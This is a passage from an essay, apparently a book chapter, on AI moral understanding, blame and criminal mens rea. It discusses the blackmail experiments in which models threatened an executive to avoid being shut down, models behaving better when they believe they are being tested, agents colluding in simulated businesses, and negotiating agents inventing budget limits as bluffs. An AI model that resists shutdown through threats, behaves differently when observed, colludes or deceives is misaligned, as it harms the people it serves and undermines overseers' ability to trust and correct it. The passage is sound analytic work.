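Moral understanding might have prevented the blackmail. Several models wrote in their reasoning that the threat was unethical and then made it anyway. The same gap between recognizing a moral reason and acting on it appeared in the experiments on moral choices described earlier. So whether more understanding would have made Alex safer or more dangerous depends on the kind of understanding.

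The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before it acted, whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This suggests that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which would make tests less reliable. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever led it to call a run real might also have made blackmail more likely.

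Newer models do much better on these tests. In *Teaching Claude why*, published in 2026, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail entirely. It also found that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that examples explaining why one action was better than another were more effective. Moral understanding, or at least training that imitates it, therefore seems to help.

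One reason for caution is that newer models are often better at spotting tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When the company suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Another reason is that good behaviour in one test may not carry over to the next. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran with the later model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran simulated vending businesses and colluded by messaging one another.

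### Was the model only playing a part?

Some people find the blackmail results unconvincing because the model may only have been playing a part. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character, and not assume that it has the character's beliefs and desires. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has usually settled on one, but a chatbot may not have. If you make it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

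Applied to the blackmail test, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before.
2. Emails about a secret affair and an imminent shutdown read like the opening of a thriller, in which the cornered machine fights back.
3. So the model wrote the threat because it suited the story, and not because it wanted to survive.
4. Therefore, the test does not show that the model is dangerous.

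The first three steps may well be right. Lynch and colleagues admitted they had placed the important pieces of information unusually close together and left the model few other options. They also said at the time they knew of no such case in real use. Claude's statements that the situation was real don't refute the objection, because a character in a thriller also believes his world is real.

But step 4 does not follow. An actor who plays a poisoner does no harm because the bottle contains water. If it contained poison, the other actor would die, even though the first was only pretending. Similarly, if Alex had been connected to a working email account at a real firm, a real executive would have received the threat. Shanahan and his co-authors accept this, pointing out that someone tricked into sending money to a real bank account would find little consolation in learning that the chatbot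 was only playing a role.

A model playing a character also takes on the character's goals. If the character is a machine determined to survive, the model will look for ways to keep that machine running, so it has functional intent, as the heat-seeking missile does. Playing such a role well takes a good deal of functional understanding, so better models could be more dangerous when they play it.

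The objection is more useful as a reason to doubt the percentages. A 96% rate in a contrived story does not mean that 96% of office agents would blackmail their managers, or even that one in a million would. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often a model encounters situations that prompt it to act like a villain, and on what it can access when that happens. Real inboxes do contain affairs, dismissals and plans to replace software, though rarely all at once. Firms are also giving agents access to more systems, and in 2026 AI agents were already responsible for real computer break-ins.

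## Can something that does not understand deserve blame?

If Alex had sent its blackmail threat to a real executive, the executive would have had good reason to disconnect it, but it is less clear that he would have had any reason to resent it. A prediction about what a machine may do next is enough to justify disconnecting it, whereas blame is about what it has already done. Blame here means moral blame, which people also assign for broken promises and cruel remarks that no law forbids.

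### Control and knowledge

As the example of the Ming vase showed, blame usually requires both control over what happened and some knowledge of what one's conduct might cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge) condition. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn describe someone who sweetens a cup of tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic, and so fails the epistemic condition.

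AI agents can meet modest versions of both conditions. The models in the blackmail test had other options, chose based on what they had read, and predicted how Johnson would react. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* grants for the sake of argument that machines have the relevant control and knowledge, but still doubts that they are the kind of agent anyone can hold responsible.

One common reason to doubt that a machine can deserve blame is that its designers determine its goals, which makes it like a person under hypnosis. But nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that give them their first goals, so anyone who makes this objection has to explain why a developer's influence excuses more than a parent's. Even if they can, the objection would apply equally to a machine with perfect moral understanding, so it doesn't show that lacking understanding excuses a machine.

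The man with the sugar lacked a fact, but people who excuse a machine for not understanding usually mean that it doesn't grasp why the facts matter, however many it has. Whether that excuses the machine depends on what blame is a response to.

### Three accounts of what blame responds to

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that blame responds to the attitude a person shows towards others. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, illustrates this with a passenger on a crowded bus who steps on your toe. It hurts just as much whether the bus threw him off balance or he stamped on you deliberately, but you would resent only the deliberate stamp, because only that shows ill will. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings "reactive attitudes". He thought we suspend many of them towards people who are not fully responsible because of how they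 are. The Open University's teaching material on Strawson gives a child and an addict as examples. We take what he called the objective attitude towards such people, trying to manage, treat or train them instead of resenting them.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person deserves blame for an action only if it came from a process that is his own and responds to reasons. For a man who keeps a wallet he found in the street, this means he must be able to recognize reasons for returning it, including some moral ones, and those reasons must fit together sensibly. They would not if he saw a reward of £100 as a reason but not a reward of £200. He must also be able to act on such reasons at least sometimes. If he would have returned the wallet had its owner been a friend, he was able to respond to reasons but did not.

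David Shoemaker thinks there are three kinds of responsibility. An action is *attributable* to someone if it expresses what she cares about. She is *answerable* for it if she can give her reasons for doing it instead of something else, which is close to what Gardner calls basic responsibility. She is *accountable* for it if it is fitting to resent her for it, which requires the capacity for proper regard for other people.

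| Account | What the agent must be able to do | Understanding this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | Show ill will or indifference to someone | Enough functional understanding to foresee how the act will affect her; philosophers dispute whether moral understanding is needed too |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Recognize moral reasons and sometimes act on them | Some moral understanding |
| Shoemaker: attributability | Act from lasting concerns of its own | Functional understanding |
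| Shoemaker: answerability | Weigh the reasons for one act against those for another | Functional understanding, and a grasp of what a reason is |
| Shoemaker: accountability | Take other people's interests and feelings seriously | Moral understanding |

### The dispute over psychopaths

To test whether blame requires moral understanding, philosophers consider someone who has plenty of functional understanding but no moral understanding. Their example is the psychopath, whom they usually imagine as a rational adult who cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Real people with the diagnosis vary a good deal.

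In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) argues that we should blame psychopaths much less than other offenders. Part of his evidence comes from a test that psychologists first used on children. Even three-year-olds say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small study of prisoners, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths did not draw this distinction reliably. They tended to say that all rule-breaking was wrong whatever anyone said, perhaps because they hoped to look reformed.

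In a later study, researchers told prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to sort the list as most people would. Psychopathy no longer made a difference to how well they did, so the researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong. Levy replies that the new test measured only whether the prisoners knew how other people use moral words. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, as one would expect if the prisoners were working out a pattern.

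Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who has learned the rules of a foreign community without accepting them. She can say which acts its members consider wicked, but she doesn't see their rules as reasons for her to act. If a psychopath in a slave-owning society refused to help hunt down an escaped slave, he would break what his neighbours take to be a moral rule, and we would not blame him. Levy says the situation looks exactly the same to the psychopath when he breaks a genuine moral rule in our own society. He never registered a moral reason, so he is not defying or even ignoring one.

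Levy adds that some psychopaths have trouble imagining their own future. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these. Levy thinks someone like this cannot fully grasp that other people have plans either, so he cannot intend the special harm of cutting short someone's life plans. The argument does not cover psychopaths who plan well, and Levy says they may deserve more blame.

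In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) thinks that victims may reasonably resent a psychopath. He imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to get something they want. They foresee the same injury, have the same motive, and judge that your pain is no reason to stop. Neither considers whether it is wrong. One could have seen that it was wrong if she had thought about it, but the other is a psychopath who could not. Talbert doubts that an ability the first person never used could make her the only one you could reasonably resent.

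He is replying to Dana Nelkin, who holds that a psychopath merely lacks respect for others, whereas cruelty requires disrespect. Nelkin borrows a creature called Psychlops from the philosopher Gary Watson. The only practical judgments Psychlops can make are that something is tasty and that tastiness is a reason to eat it. If it ate you, it would be ferocious, but it seems too simple to be malicious. Nelkin doubts that psychopaths can show any more ill will than Psychlops can. Watson thinks they can, because they live among us as colleagues and relatives and can set themselves against us. He calls them cruel but does not think we can hold them accountable, since they cannot understand the demand we would be making.

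Levy's case of the escaped slave is less convincing than it first appears, because a psychopath can see a difference between leaving the slave alone and robbing a pensioner, even if he does not see it as a moral one. Leaving the slave alone hurts nobody, but a psychopath who robs a pensioner knows that she is frightened and decides that her fear does not count. Talbert seems right that we can hold this decision against him. But Levy may still be right about the amount of blame, because people who know that fear matters and inflict it anyway seem worse. Their views are closer than they sound, since Levy mostly argues for reducing blame rather than eliminating it, and Talbert allows that psychopaths may deserve only something close to resentment rather than resentment itself.

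### What the two sides imply for a machine

Neither Levy nor Talbert discusses machines, but a language model looks much like Levy's anthropologist. It has learned from text which acts people call wrong, and it can explain their reasons, but it may not accept any of those reasons. If so, Levy's view implies that a harmful act by a model has little or no moral content, and that we should blame the model little or not at all.

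Several models in the blackmail test wrote that the threat was unethical and then sent it. If they understood why blackmail is wrong, they would resemble the worst kind of human wrongdoer, who knows better and does not care. If they were only reporting what people say about blackmail, Levy would excuse them. The transcripts look the same in both cases, and the experiments on moral reasoning described earlier do not settle which is true.

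On Talbert's view, a machine would deserve blame if it judged Johnson's distress to be no reason to hold back, even if it lacked moral understanding. Very simple systems still would not deserve blame. The pricing program that learned to collude by trial and error, for example, is even less sophisticated than Psychlops. A language model that runs an office's email is more like the psychopath, since it deals with people in their own language and weighs many kinds of considerations.

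However, contempt has to belong to someone. Libert and colleagues found that a model's moral choices can change greatly with the wording alone. If a person's concern for others changed that easily, it would be hard to say that they either despised or respected them. A model may also be playing a character, and the contempt might then belong to the character and end with the story. Current models therefore seem to be poor targets for blame even on Talbert's view, but because they lack a settled attitude rather than because they lack moral understanding. This excuse may get weaker as developers try to make models more consistent.

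### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for what they called "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent is morally *accountable* for any good or evil it is the source of, whether or not it has a mind, but morally *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. (This is nearly the reverse of Shoemaker's usage, in which accountability is the most demanding of the three.) They thought we could call a search-and-rescue dog a moral agent because it is the source of something good, without claiming that it deserves praise for its motives.

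Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that calling something a moral agent already means that we can evaluate it as responsible. Floridi and Sanders could reply that they are free to define their terms. But then what they call accountability only identifies which system did the harm and needs correcting, as an engineer might trace a leak to a particular valve. A machine can be accountable in that sense without deserving blame.

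Other philosophers think that a machine would need conscious experience to be a moral agent. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require it, so that nobody can settle whether a machine could be a moral agent without settling whether it could be conscious. Véliz makes a more specific argument about pleasure and pain. She imagines a "moral zombie", a creature that acts exactly as we do, giving to charity and betraying its friends, but feels nothing. Her case against blaming it runs roughly as follows:

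1. Only something that can act for moral reasons can deserve blame.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can understand this.
4. A moral zombie has felt neither.
5. Therefore, a moral zombie cannot deserve blame.

Véliz thinks that present algorithms are like moral zombies in this respect, though they copy only some of what people do. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it may move, but she doubts that it moves for the reason you gave. She also notes that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which suggests that feeling less makes it harder to care about what others feel. She claims that feeling is necessary for moral agency, not that it is enough, so her argument is consistent with psychopaths feeling some pain.

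Véliz's argument now depends almost entirely on step 3, because some of her other support is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. But people now change what language models do by giving them reasons in ordinary language. Fish and colleagues, for example, led GPT-4 to raise its prices with a sentence about price wars. Véliz also worried that a machine would follow crude rules in place of morality, such as a rule against making people cry, which would stop it from vaccinating children. Language models do not work from a list of such rules, and they do not make this mistake about vaccination.

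*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) disputes that step. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs moral understanding but, like Hills, treats it as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling anything. A being that had never felt pain could know how pain changes what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad.

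People also understand a good deal that they have not felt. We know that it is wrong to torment an octopus, and why, although nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus. Véliz, who anticipated this point, requires only that we have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not that we have felt every kind of pain. She says that a person who has never given birth can still sympathize with someone in labour. Semler replies that a little experience provides less understanding than this suggests. Someone who has been sad now and then does not thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend might be annoyed if she said she did. She would come to understand it mostly by listening and thinking, which a being without feelings might also be able to do.

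Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. It also concerns only what is possible in principle and does not show that any current system qualifies. Semler also concedes that it will not persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions. Shoemaker, whom Véliz quotes, wrote that someone who could not feel could not care, so all her options would be on an equal footing.

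I think Semler is right that a machine could learn nearly everything about pain without feeling it. It is less clear that this knowledge would make another person's pain *matter* to the machine. A purely functional desire, such as a disposition to keep people from harm, might be enough to make it behave kindly. Semler's examples do not settle whether blame depends on what an agent is disposed to do or on what it feels, so they leave open whether such a desire would also be enough to make the machine blameworthy when it was unkind.

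### Holding a machine responsible anyway

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) draws on recent accounts of responsibility to argue that there are ways to hold AI systems responsible. Most of the philosophers above first ask whether a machine *is* responsible, but Tigard starts from the ways people hold each other responsible. These serve several purposes and don't all require the same thing of their target. Fining a company can make sense even though the company is unlikely to feel remorse. Similarly, correcting a machine's bad behaviour might lead it to behave better, at least if it can learn from the correction.

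Tigard acknowledges that this departs from the fuller responsibility we ascribe to people. It also gives a different kind of reason for blame. If telling a model off improved its later answers, that would justify doing so, just as it might justify scolding a puppy, but it would not show that either deserved it. Developers can also adjust a model's weights without expressing disapproval, so they may have less use for blame than parents do.

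He also notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system more intelligent than the people imposing them. If he is right, sanctions would become less useful as machines became more capable, although the more capable machines might be the most likely to deserve blame.

### Blame for not understanding

Ignorance doesn't always excuse a person. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to a pregnant patient without knowing that it is dangerous in pregnancy, because she hasn't opened a safety bulletin in three years. Most people would blame her, because she should have known. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

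*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views of what makes ignorance culpable. According to volitionism, the doctor is to blame only if she was aware at some point that she ought to inform herself and did not. According to attributionism, she is to blame if she stayed ignorant because she did not care enough about her patients, even if it never occurred to her to read the bulletins.

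Volitionism can excuse many people. As Talbert explains, the philosopher Gideon Rosen argued that someone who does not know she is acting wrongly is blameworthy only if her ignorance results from an earlier occasion when she knowingly did wrong. We rarely have good evidence of such an occasion, so Rosen concluded that we are rarely entitled to blame anyone. William FitzPatrick replied that a person is blameworthy if we could reasonably have expected her to avoid or correct her ignorance.

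Suppose that a hospital asks an AI agent to free up space on a server. The agent deletes a folder of old scans without opening it, and a surgeon needs one of them the next day. The agent did not know what was in the folder, but it could have looked. If it wrote in its plan that it ought to check the folder first, but skipped that step to finish sooner, its behaviour would look like culpable ignorance as volitionism describes it. An attributionist would ask whether it failed to look because it cared too little about the patients. A machine that cannot care about anything also cares too little about them, but this is hardly a fault. So attributionists still need to know whether the agent is capable of concern.

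Often the machine never had a chance to know better. There was no moment before the Tempe crash at which Uber's software could have chosen to learn about people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Someone at Uber did have that chance, so when we trace the ignorance back to its source we reach a person. (Whether there is always such a person is the problem of responsibility gaps.)

Newer agents make this tracing harder because they decide which files to read and write notes for later use. Such an agent could leave an inconvenient fact out of its notes and act a week later without knowing it. Its ignorance would be partly its own doing, as the doctor's was. But the agent would be blameworthy only if it was the kind of thing that could deserve blame when it left the fact out.

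### How people in fact blame machines

Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can deserve blame, but ordinary people tend to attribute some responsibility to autonomous robots, according to research by Furlough and colleagues mentioned in Letras Libres' *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (2023).

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) compares how people blame humans and machines. It reports experiments using dozens of short scenarios, in which one group of Americans read that a human had performed an action and another group read that a machine had. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm takes a 50% chance of saving everyone instead of saving half the inhabitants for certain. The gamble fails and many people die. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, who at least seemed to have tried to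 save everyone. Across the scenarios, people tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Minjoo Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined whether people blame an AI system more when they think it has a mind. In the first of three studies, participants read about wrongs based on real incidents involving AI. Those who saw more of a mind in the system also blamed it more. This was only a correlation, so in the other two studies Joo varied how human the system seemed, for instance by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed the system more when it seemed more human. When they had to divide the blame among everyone involved, they also blamed the company less. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company just as much as when the system seemed less human, so the drop may have come from having to divide a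 fixed amount of blame.

Joo's results fit Strawson's account quite well, since people who see a mind in a machine can also see ill will in it. Hidalgo's results suggest that people usually see little ill will in machines and judge them more as they would a faulty product. Someone who calls an algorithm's decision "wrong" may mean only that the algorithm worked badly.

Neither set of results shows what a machine deserves. Someone who walks into a chair and then kicks it is really angry, but the chair doesn't deserve her anger. A defender of Strawson might say that, on his view, there is no standard of desert entirely outside our practice of blaming. But that practice includes ways of correcting misplaced blame. The passenger on the bus stops resenting the man who stepped on his toe once he learns that the driver had braked hard. Joo's participants blamed an AI system more after reading about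 its height and hobby, and many of them might take that blame back if they learned that it had neither.

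## Could an AI system meet the legal tests for a guilty mind?

No US court can currently convict an AI system of a crime. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that federal criminal law applies to legal "persons", which include humans and companies but not software, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes ruling out personhood for AI. A legislature could change this, but prosecutors would then have to prove *mens rea*. *Mens rea* is narrower than moral blame, so a machine might conceivably have it without deserving blame.

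### How courts convict people and companies

Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts regularly infer intent from conduct, and that persistence in the face of obstacles is one of the signs they look for. For example, a driver who hits his business partner may have had an accident, but if he misses, turns the car round and drives at his partner again, a jury is unlikely to believe that he meant no harm.

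Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. The US Supreme Court upheld criminal liability for companies in 1909, in a case against a railroad. Under a doctrine called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a court can attribute an employee's act and state of mind to the company if she was doing her job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code is stricter and generally lets courts attribute only senior officials' states of mind to the company.

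Sometimes no single employee has the required knowledge. Suppose a bank must report any customer who withdraws more than $10,000 in a day. One cashier knows that a man withdrew $6,000 in the morning, another knows that he withdrew $6,000 in the afternoon, and a clerk knows the rule. None of them knows that the bank must file a report. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what each employee knows and treat the bank as knowing that it had to file one. A federal appeals court accepted a version of the doctrine in 1987, in a case against the Bank of New England.

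So a defendant can be guilty without having a mind of its own. But everything the bank "knew" was in some employee's head, and an AI system has no employees. A court could attribute a developer's state of mind to the system, but then it could usually convict the developer instead. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, focus on what they call "Hard AI Crime", where no person is guilty. In their example, a university uses a carefully designed program to buy class materials for new students. The program learns to order radioactive material by analyzing students' online discussions of engineering projects, and some of the students die. Nobody intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, so a court has no guilty state of mind to attribute to the program.

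### Hallevy's case for convicting the machine

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks courts could convict the program itself. His *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposes three models of liability. Under the first, someone who uses a machine to commit a crime is guilty of it, like the man who switched the labels on the morphine. Under the second, programmers and users can be liable for a crime they did not plan but should have foreseen. Under the third, the machine is directly liable.

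His argument for direct liability, as Abbott and Sarch quote it, is that an offence consists of external and internal elements, and the court may convict any defendant that meets them all, whether it is a "human, corporate or AI entity". He sees no substantive legal difference between convicting companies and convicting machines.

Companies are a weaker precedent than Hallevy suggests, because their *mens rea* comes from people. Meeting every element of an offence is also not always enough for guilt, since the insanity defence can excuse someone who killed intentionally. Hallevy could reply that insanity and infancy are special exceptions, and that a machine is neither ill nor a child. But we would need to know why the law makes those exceptions before deciding that they have no counterpart for machines.

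### Can software believe and intend?

Lagioia and Sartor (2020), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, examine whether a machine could meet the internal elements of a crime. They imagine a medical robot that kills a patient by giving him a drug he is allergic to. In one version, the robot follows the usual protocol and does not know about the allergy. In the other, it knows the allergy will make the drug fatal and gives it to him anyway, perhaps to save the cost of his treatment. A human doctor would be innocent in the first version and a murderer in the second.

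They divide awareness into perceiving the facts, comprehending them and predicting what will happen next. The robot would need to read about the allergy in the patient's notes, connect it with the drug, and predict his death. Their model of intention is based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, and engineers have also used it to design software. A program of this type stores beliefs, goals and plans, and it intends whichever plan it has selected to carry out. A state of the program counts as a belief if the program enters that state because of certain facts and then behaves as those facts require. A state counts as a goal if the program tends to bring about some result while in that state, and leaves it once it has succeeded.

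An investigator could, in principle, inspect such a program to find its intention. A language model has no store labelled "plans", and Lagioia and Sartor admit that inspection may not work for deep neural networks. They suggest two alternatives. One is to ask the system, though it might lie if that served its goals. The other is to presume, as courts sometimes do with people, that an agent intended a result if it was fully aware of what it was doing and could have anticipated that the result was highly likely. This presumption is the most practical of the three methods, but it blurs the line between purpose and knowledge. Under it, a court would presume that the nurse who gave a fatal dose to quiet her patient intended his death, although she knew he would die and did not want him to.

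In one real case, a program did the forbidden act without a guilty mind. In 2014 a group of artists exhibiting in Zurich gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to buy something at random from an online black market. It bought fake designer jeans, a pair of trainers and ten ecstasy pills, among other things. The authorities seized the program and its purchases, but dropped the case three months later because of the public interest in the questions the artwork raised. Buying ecstasy is the *actus reus* of a drug offence. But the program chose at random and could just as easily have bought another pair of trainers, so it was not aiming at drugs in any sense.

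### Two experiments on AI agents

Gervais and Nay tested whether modern agents show the signs of purpose that courts look for in people. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system. As it worked, the researchers put obstacles in its way, such as missing software, files it had no permission to use, network port conflicts and a corrupted configuration. They randomly varied the order and severity of these obstacles across 50 trials.

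The agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it often mentioned its earlier failures when it changed its approach. Sometimes it started again in another programming language. When it gave up, it reported what had stopped it and did not substitute an easier task. In several of those trials, it had written a complete program that only the faults kept from running. The agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault were present. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs were not enough and it had to find a new method.

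In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer had instructions to keep costs low, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller had instructions to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or tactical advice. They reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the rounds allowed, and the contracts contained terms that nobody had suggested. The agents also bluffed by inventing budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

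Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their controlled settings do not represent all AI systems and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. Seeing no change of goal in fifty trials is also compatible with the agent changing its goal up to about 6% of the time. This result does not show how often the agent succeeded, or how it compares with a person or a simpler program. The AI agent Claude Code built and ran both experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for somebody else to repeat the work.

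The first experiment is still fairly good evidence of functional intent, since the agent kept to one goal and found new ways to pursue it. It is little evidence of criminal intent, because the goal was lawful and came from the researchers. The bluffing is closer to what a criminal court would care about, since fraud involves deceiving someone for gain. But people often invent budget limits when they haggle, and a model may simply have learned to talk as they do. It would help to know whether the buyer stopped mentioning its imaginary budget once the bluff no longer lowered the price.

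### Using a machine's intent to reach people

Gervais and Nay, who do not want courts to convict machines, argue that legal intent is better understood as a tool for allocating responsibility, and that it has never been simply a report of what goes on in a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer that he was serious.

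This account works well for contracts but is less convincing for crime. Zehmer could lose even if he really was joking, because the buyer had relied on what he said. A jury that infers intent from a driver's conduct is treating the conduct as evidence of his state of mind, and he can rebut the inference by showing that his steering had failed. Outwardly, the failed poisoner only stirred sugar into a cup of tea, and he is guilty only because of what he really intended. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is the harder case, and that conduct might count as intentional for a civil claim but not for a criminal one.

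They propose that courts consider five factors: how much initiative a system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. Only the first two have much to do with intent in the ordinary sense. The others are reasons to hold somebody responsible, which makes sense given that Gervais and Nay want the responsibility to fall on the people and companies behind the machine. (The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would rather treat AI systems as risky agents that have no intentions.)

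Mukherjee and Chang have a similar aim. In their example, someone asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say that he never asked for any copying. Under "operational agency", a court would examine three observable features of the system:

- how far it directs its behaviour towards a goal, as a proxy for intent;
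- how it predicts the results of its actions, as a proxy for foresight;
- what safeguards it has, as a proxy for the standard of care.

The court would then work out how the system and the people involved contributed to the harm, and divide culpability among the developers, the company that deployed the system and the user. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund that his master let him manage. If a deal left a debt unpaid, the creditor could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal. A Roman court could therefore decide who owed what without deciding whether the slave was responsible.

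Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, try to measure functional intent. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system between 0 and 4 points each for purpose (*P*), foresight (*F*), volition (*V*, acting without a prompt), temporal commitment (*T*, keeping to a plan over time) and coherence (*C*). The overall score is the average,

(*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5,

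which places the system at one of five levels. A score of at least 2 means level 2, at least 3 means level 3, and at least 3.6 means level 4, the highest. They estimate that an agent that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer would score about 3.0. The separate marks in the table are invented to show how the test works.

| System | *P* | *F* | *V* | *T* | *C* | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
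| Contract-drafting agent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| The same agent with less memory | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| A persistent agent with no foresight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |

As the second row shows, developers can lower a system's score by changing its design, which is the idea's main attraction. The third row shows a weakness, because an agent that foresees nothing scores higher than the contract-drafting agent, though a court would want to treat the two very differently. Chiappetta and Mahari offer the test as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, and they say that nobody has validated it yet. Even a validated test could not replace a finding of *mens rea*, because a court has to decide whether the defendant intended a particular result, and a very purposeful nurse can still kill a patient by accident.

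### One agent at four levels of *mens rea*

Suppose an AI agent sets the doses on a hospital's morphine pumps, and a patient dies of an overdose. If the hospital has kept good records, investigators can restore the agent to the state it was in before it set the dose, change one detail, and see what it does, which they could never do with a nurse.

**Purpose.** Drawing on Bratman, Abbott and Sarch suggest that an AI system acts with the purpose of causing an outcome if it guides its behaviour to make that outcome more likely, looks for opportunities to bring it about, and adjusts when conditions change. Investigators could rerun the agent with a note saying that a nurse has just given the patient an antidote. If the agent responded by raising the dose until it was fatal again, it would be hard to deny that it was aiming at the patient's death, even if the death was only a means of freeing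 a bed.

The test is less clear when a system aims at something closely connected with the harm. Abbott and Sarch imagine a self-driving car that tries to reduce the number of shadows on the road, because this improves other measures of its driving, and therefore hits the pedestrians who cast them. They suspect that this counts as purpose, because hitting people is the car's means of removing shadows, but they leave the question open. The reruns might also give different results. If the agent raised the dose in 55 runs out of 100, it would be unclear what it intended on the night the patient died. This could realistically happen, since Libert and colleagues found that wording alone can change a model's choices.

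**Knowledge.** On Abbott and Sarch's account, the agent knows that the dose will kill if it has enough of the right dispositions, such as saying so when asked, acting as if it were true, and changing its plans on learning that it is false. In people these dispositions usually occur together, but GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to follow it. An agent might likewise answer that 100 milligrams would be fatal and then order 100 milligrams. If a nurse did this, we would say she had forgotten or was not thinking. A model trained on medical textbooks can state the danger of almost any drug, so if a correct answer were enough for knowledge, nearly all its fatal mistakes would look like murder. The court would need evidence that the information affected the decision.

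**Recklessness.** The best evidence of recklessness would be a log showing that the agent wrote that the dose might stop the patient's breathing and then ordered it anyway. The Code requires that a reckless person "consciously" disregards the risk. An agent could meet this requirement if "consciously" means only that the risk figured in the decision. If it means felt awareness, there is no good evidence that any current system could meet it. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and someone other than the agent may have decided what was justifiable. If the hospital had told the agent to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death to keep the ward quiet, there would be a stronger case for charging the hospital with recklessness than the agent.

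**Negligence.** A person can be negligent without thinking about the risk at all, but the test is still hard to apply to a machine. The Code compares the defendant with a reasonable person in her situation, and it is unclear whether to compare the agent with a careful nurse or with other agents. Hart's question, whether the defendant had the capacity to do better, is more useful here. If an agent misses a misplaced decimal point but notices it in 95 of 100 reruns, it presumably had the capacity to notice it the first time. If it never notices the error, it lacked that capacity, and the fault lies with whoever put it in charge of the pumps. However, an occasional slip is not enough for negligence under the Code. And if Greenberg is right that blame for negligence also requires too little concern for others, we cannot tell from the reruns whether the agent is to blame.

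Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court might treat an AI system as negligent if its developers were. This would add little, because a prosecutor could charge the developers themselves. An AI agent could plausibly meet the tests for purpose and knowledge if courts read them in functional terms. Negligence may be the hardest test to apply to a machine, even though it is the least demanding test of a person's mental state.

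### Intentional but not culpable

An agent may have *mens rea* without being culpable, according to *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law that is due to produce a book in 2027 or 2028. The project defines AI crime as conduct by an agent that pursues its assigned goal strategically, against the intentions of its developers or users or against ethical norms, and in a way that would be a crime if a human did it with the required *mens rea*. It places such agents between persons and things. In its view, they may commit crimes intentionally but, like children, are not culpable and should not be punished.

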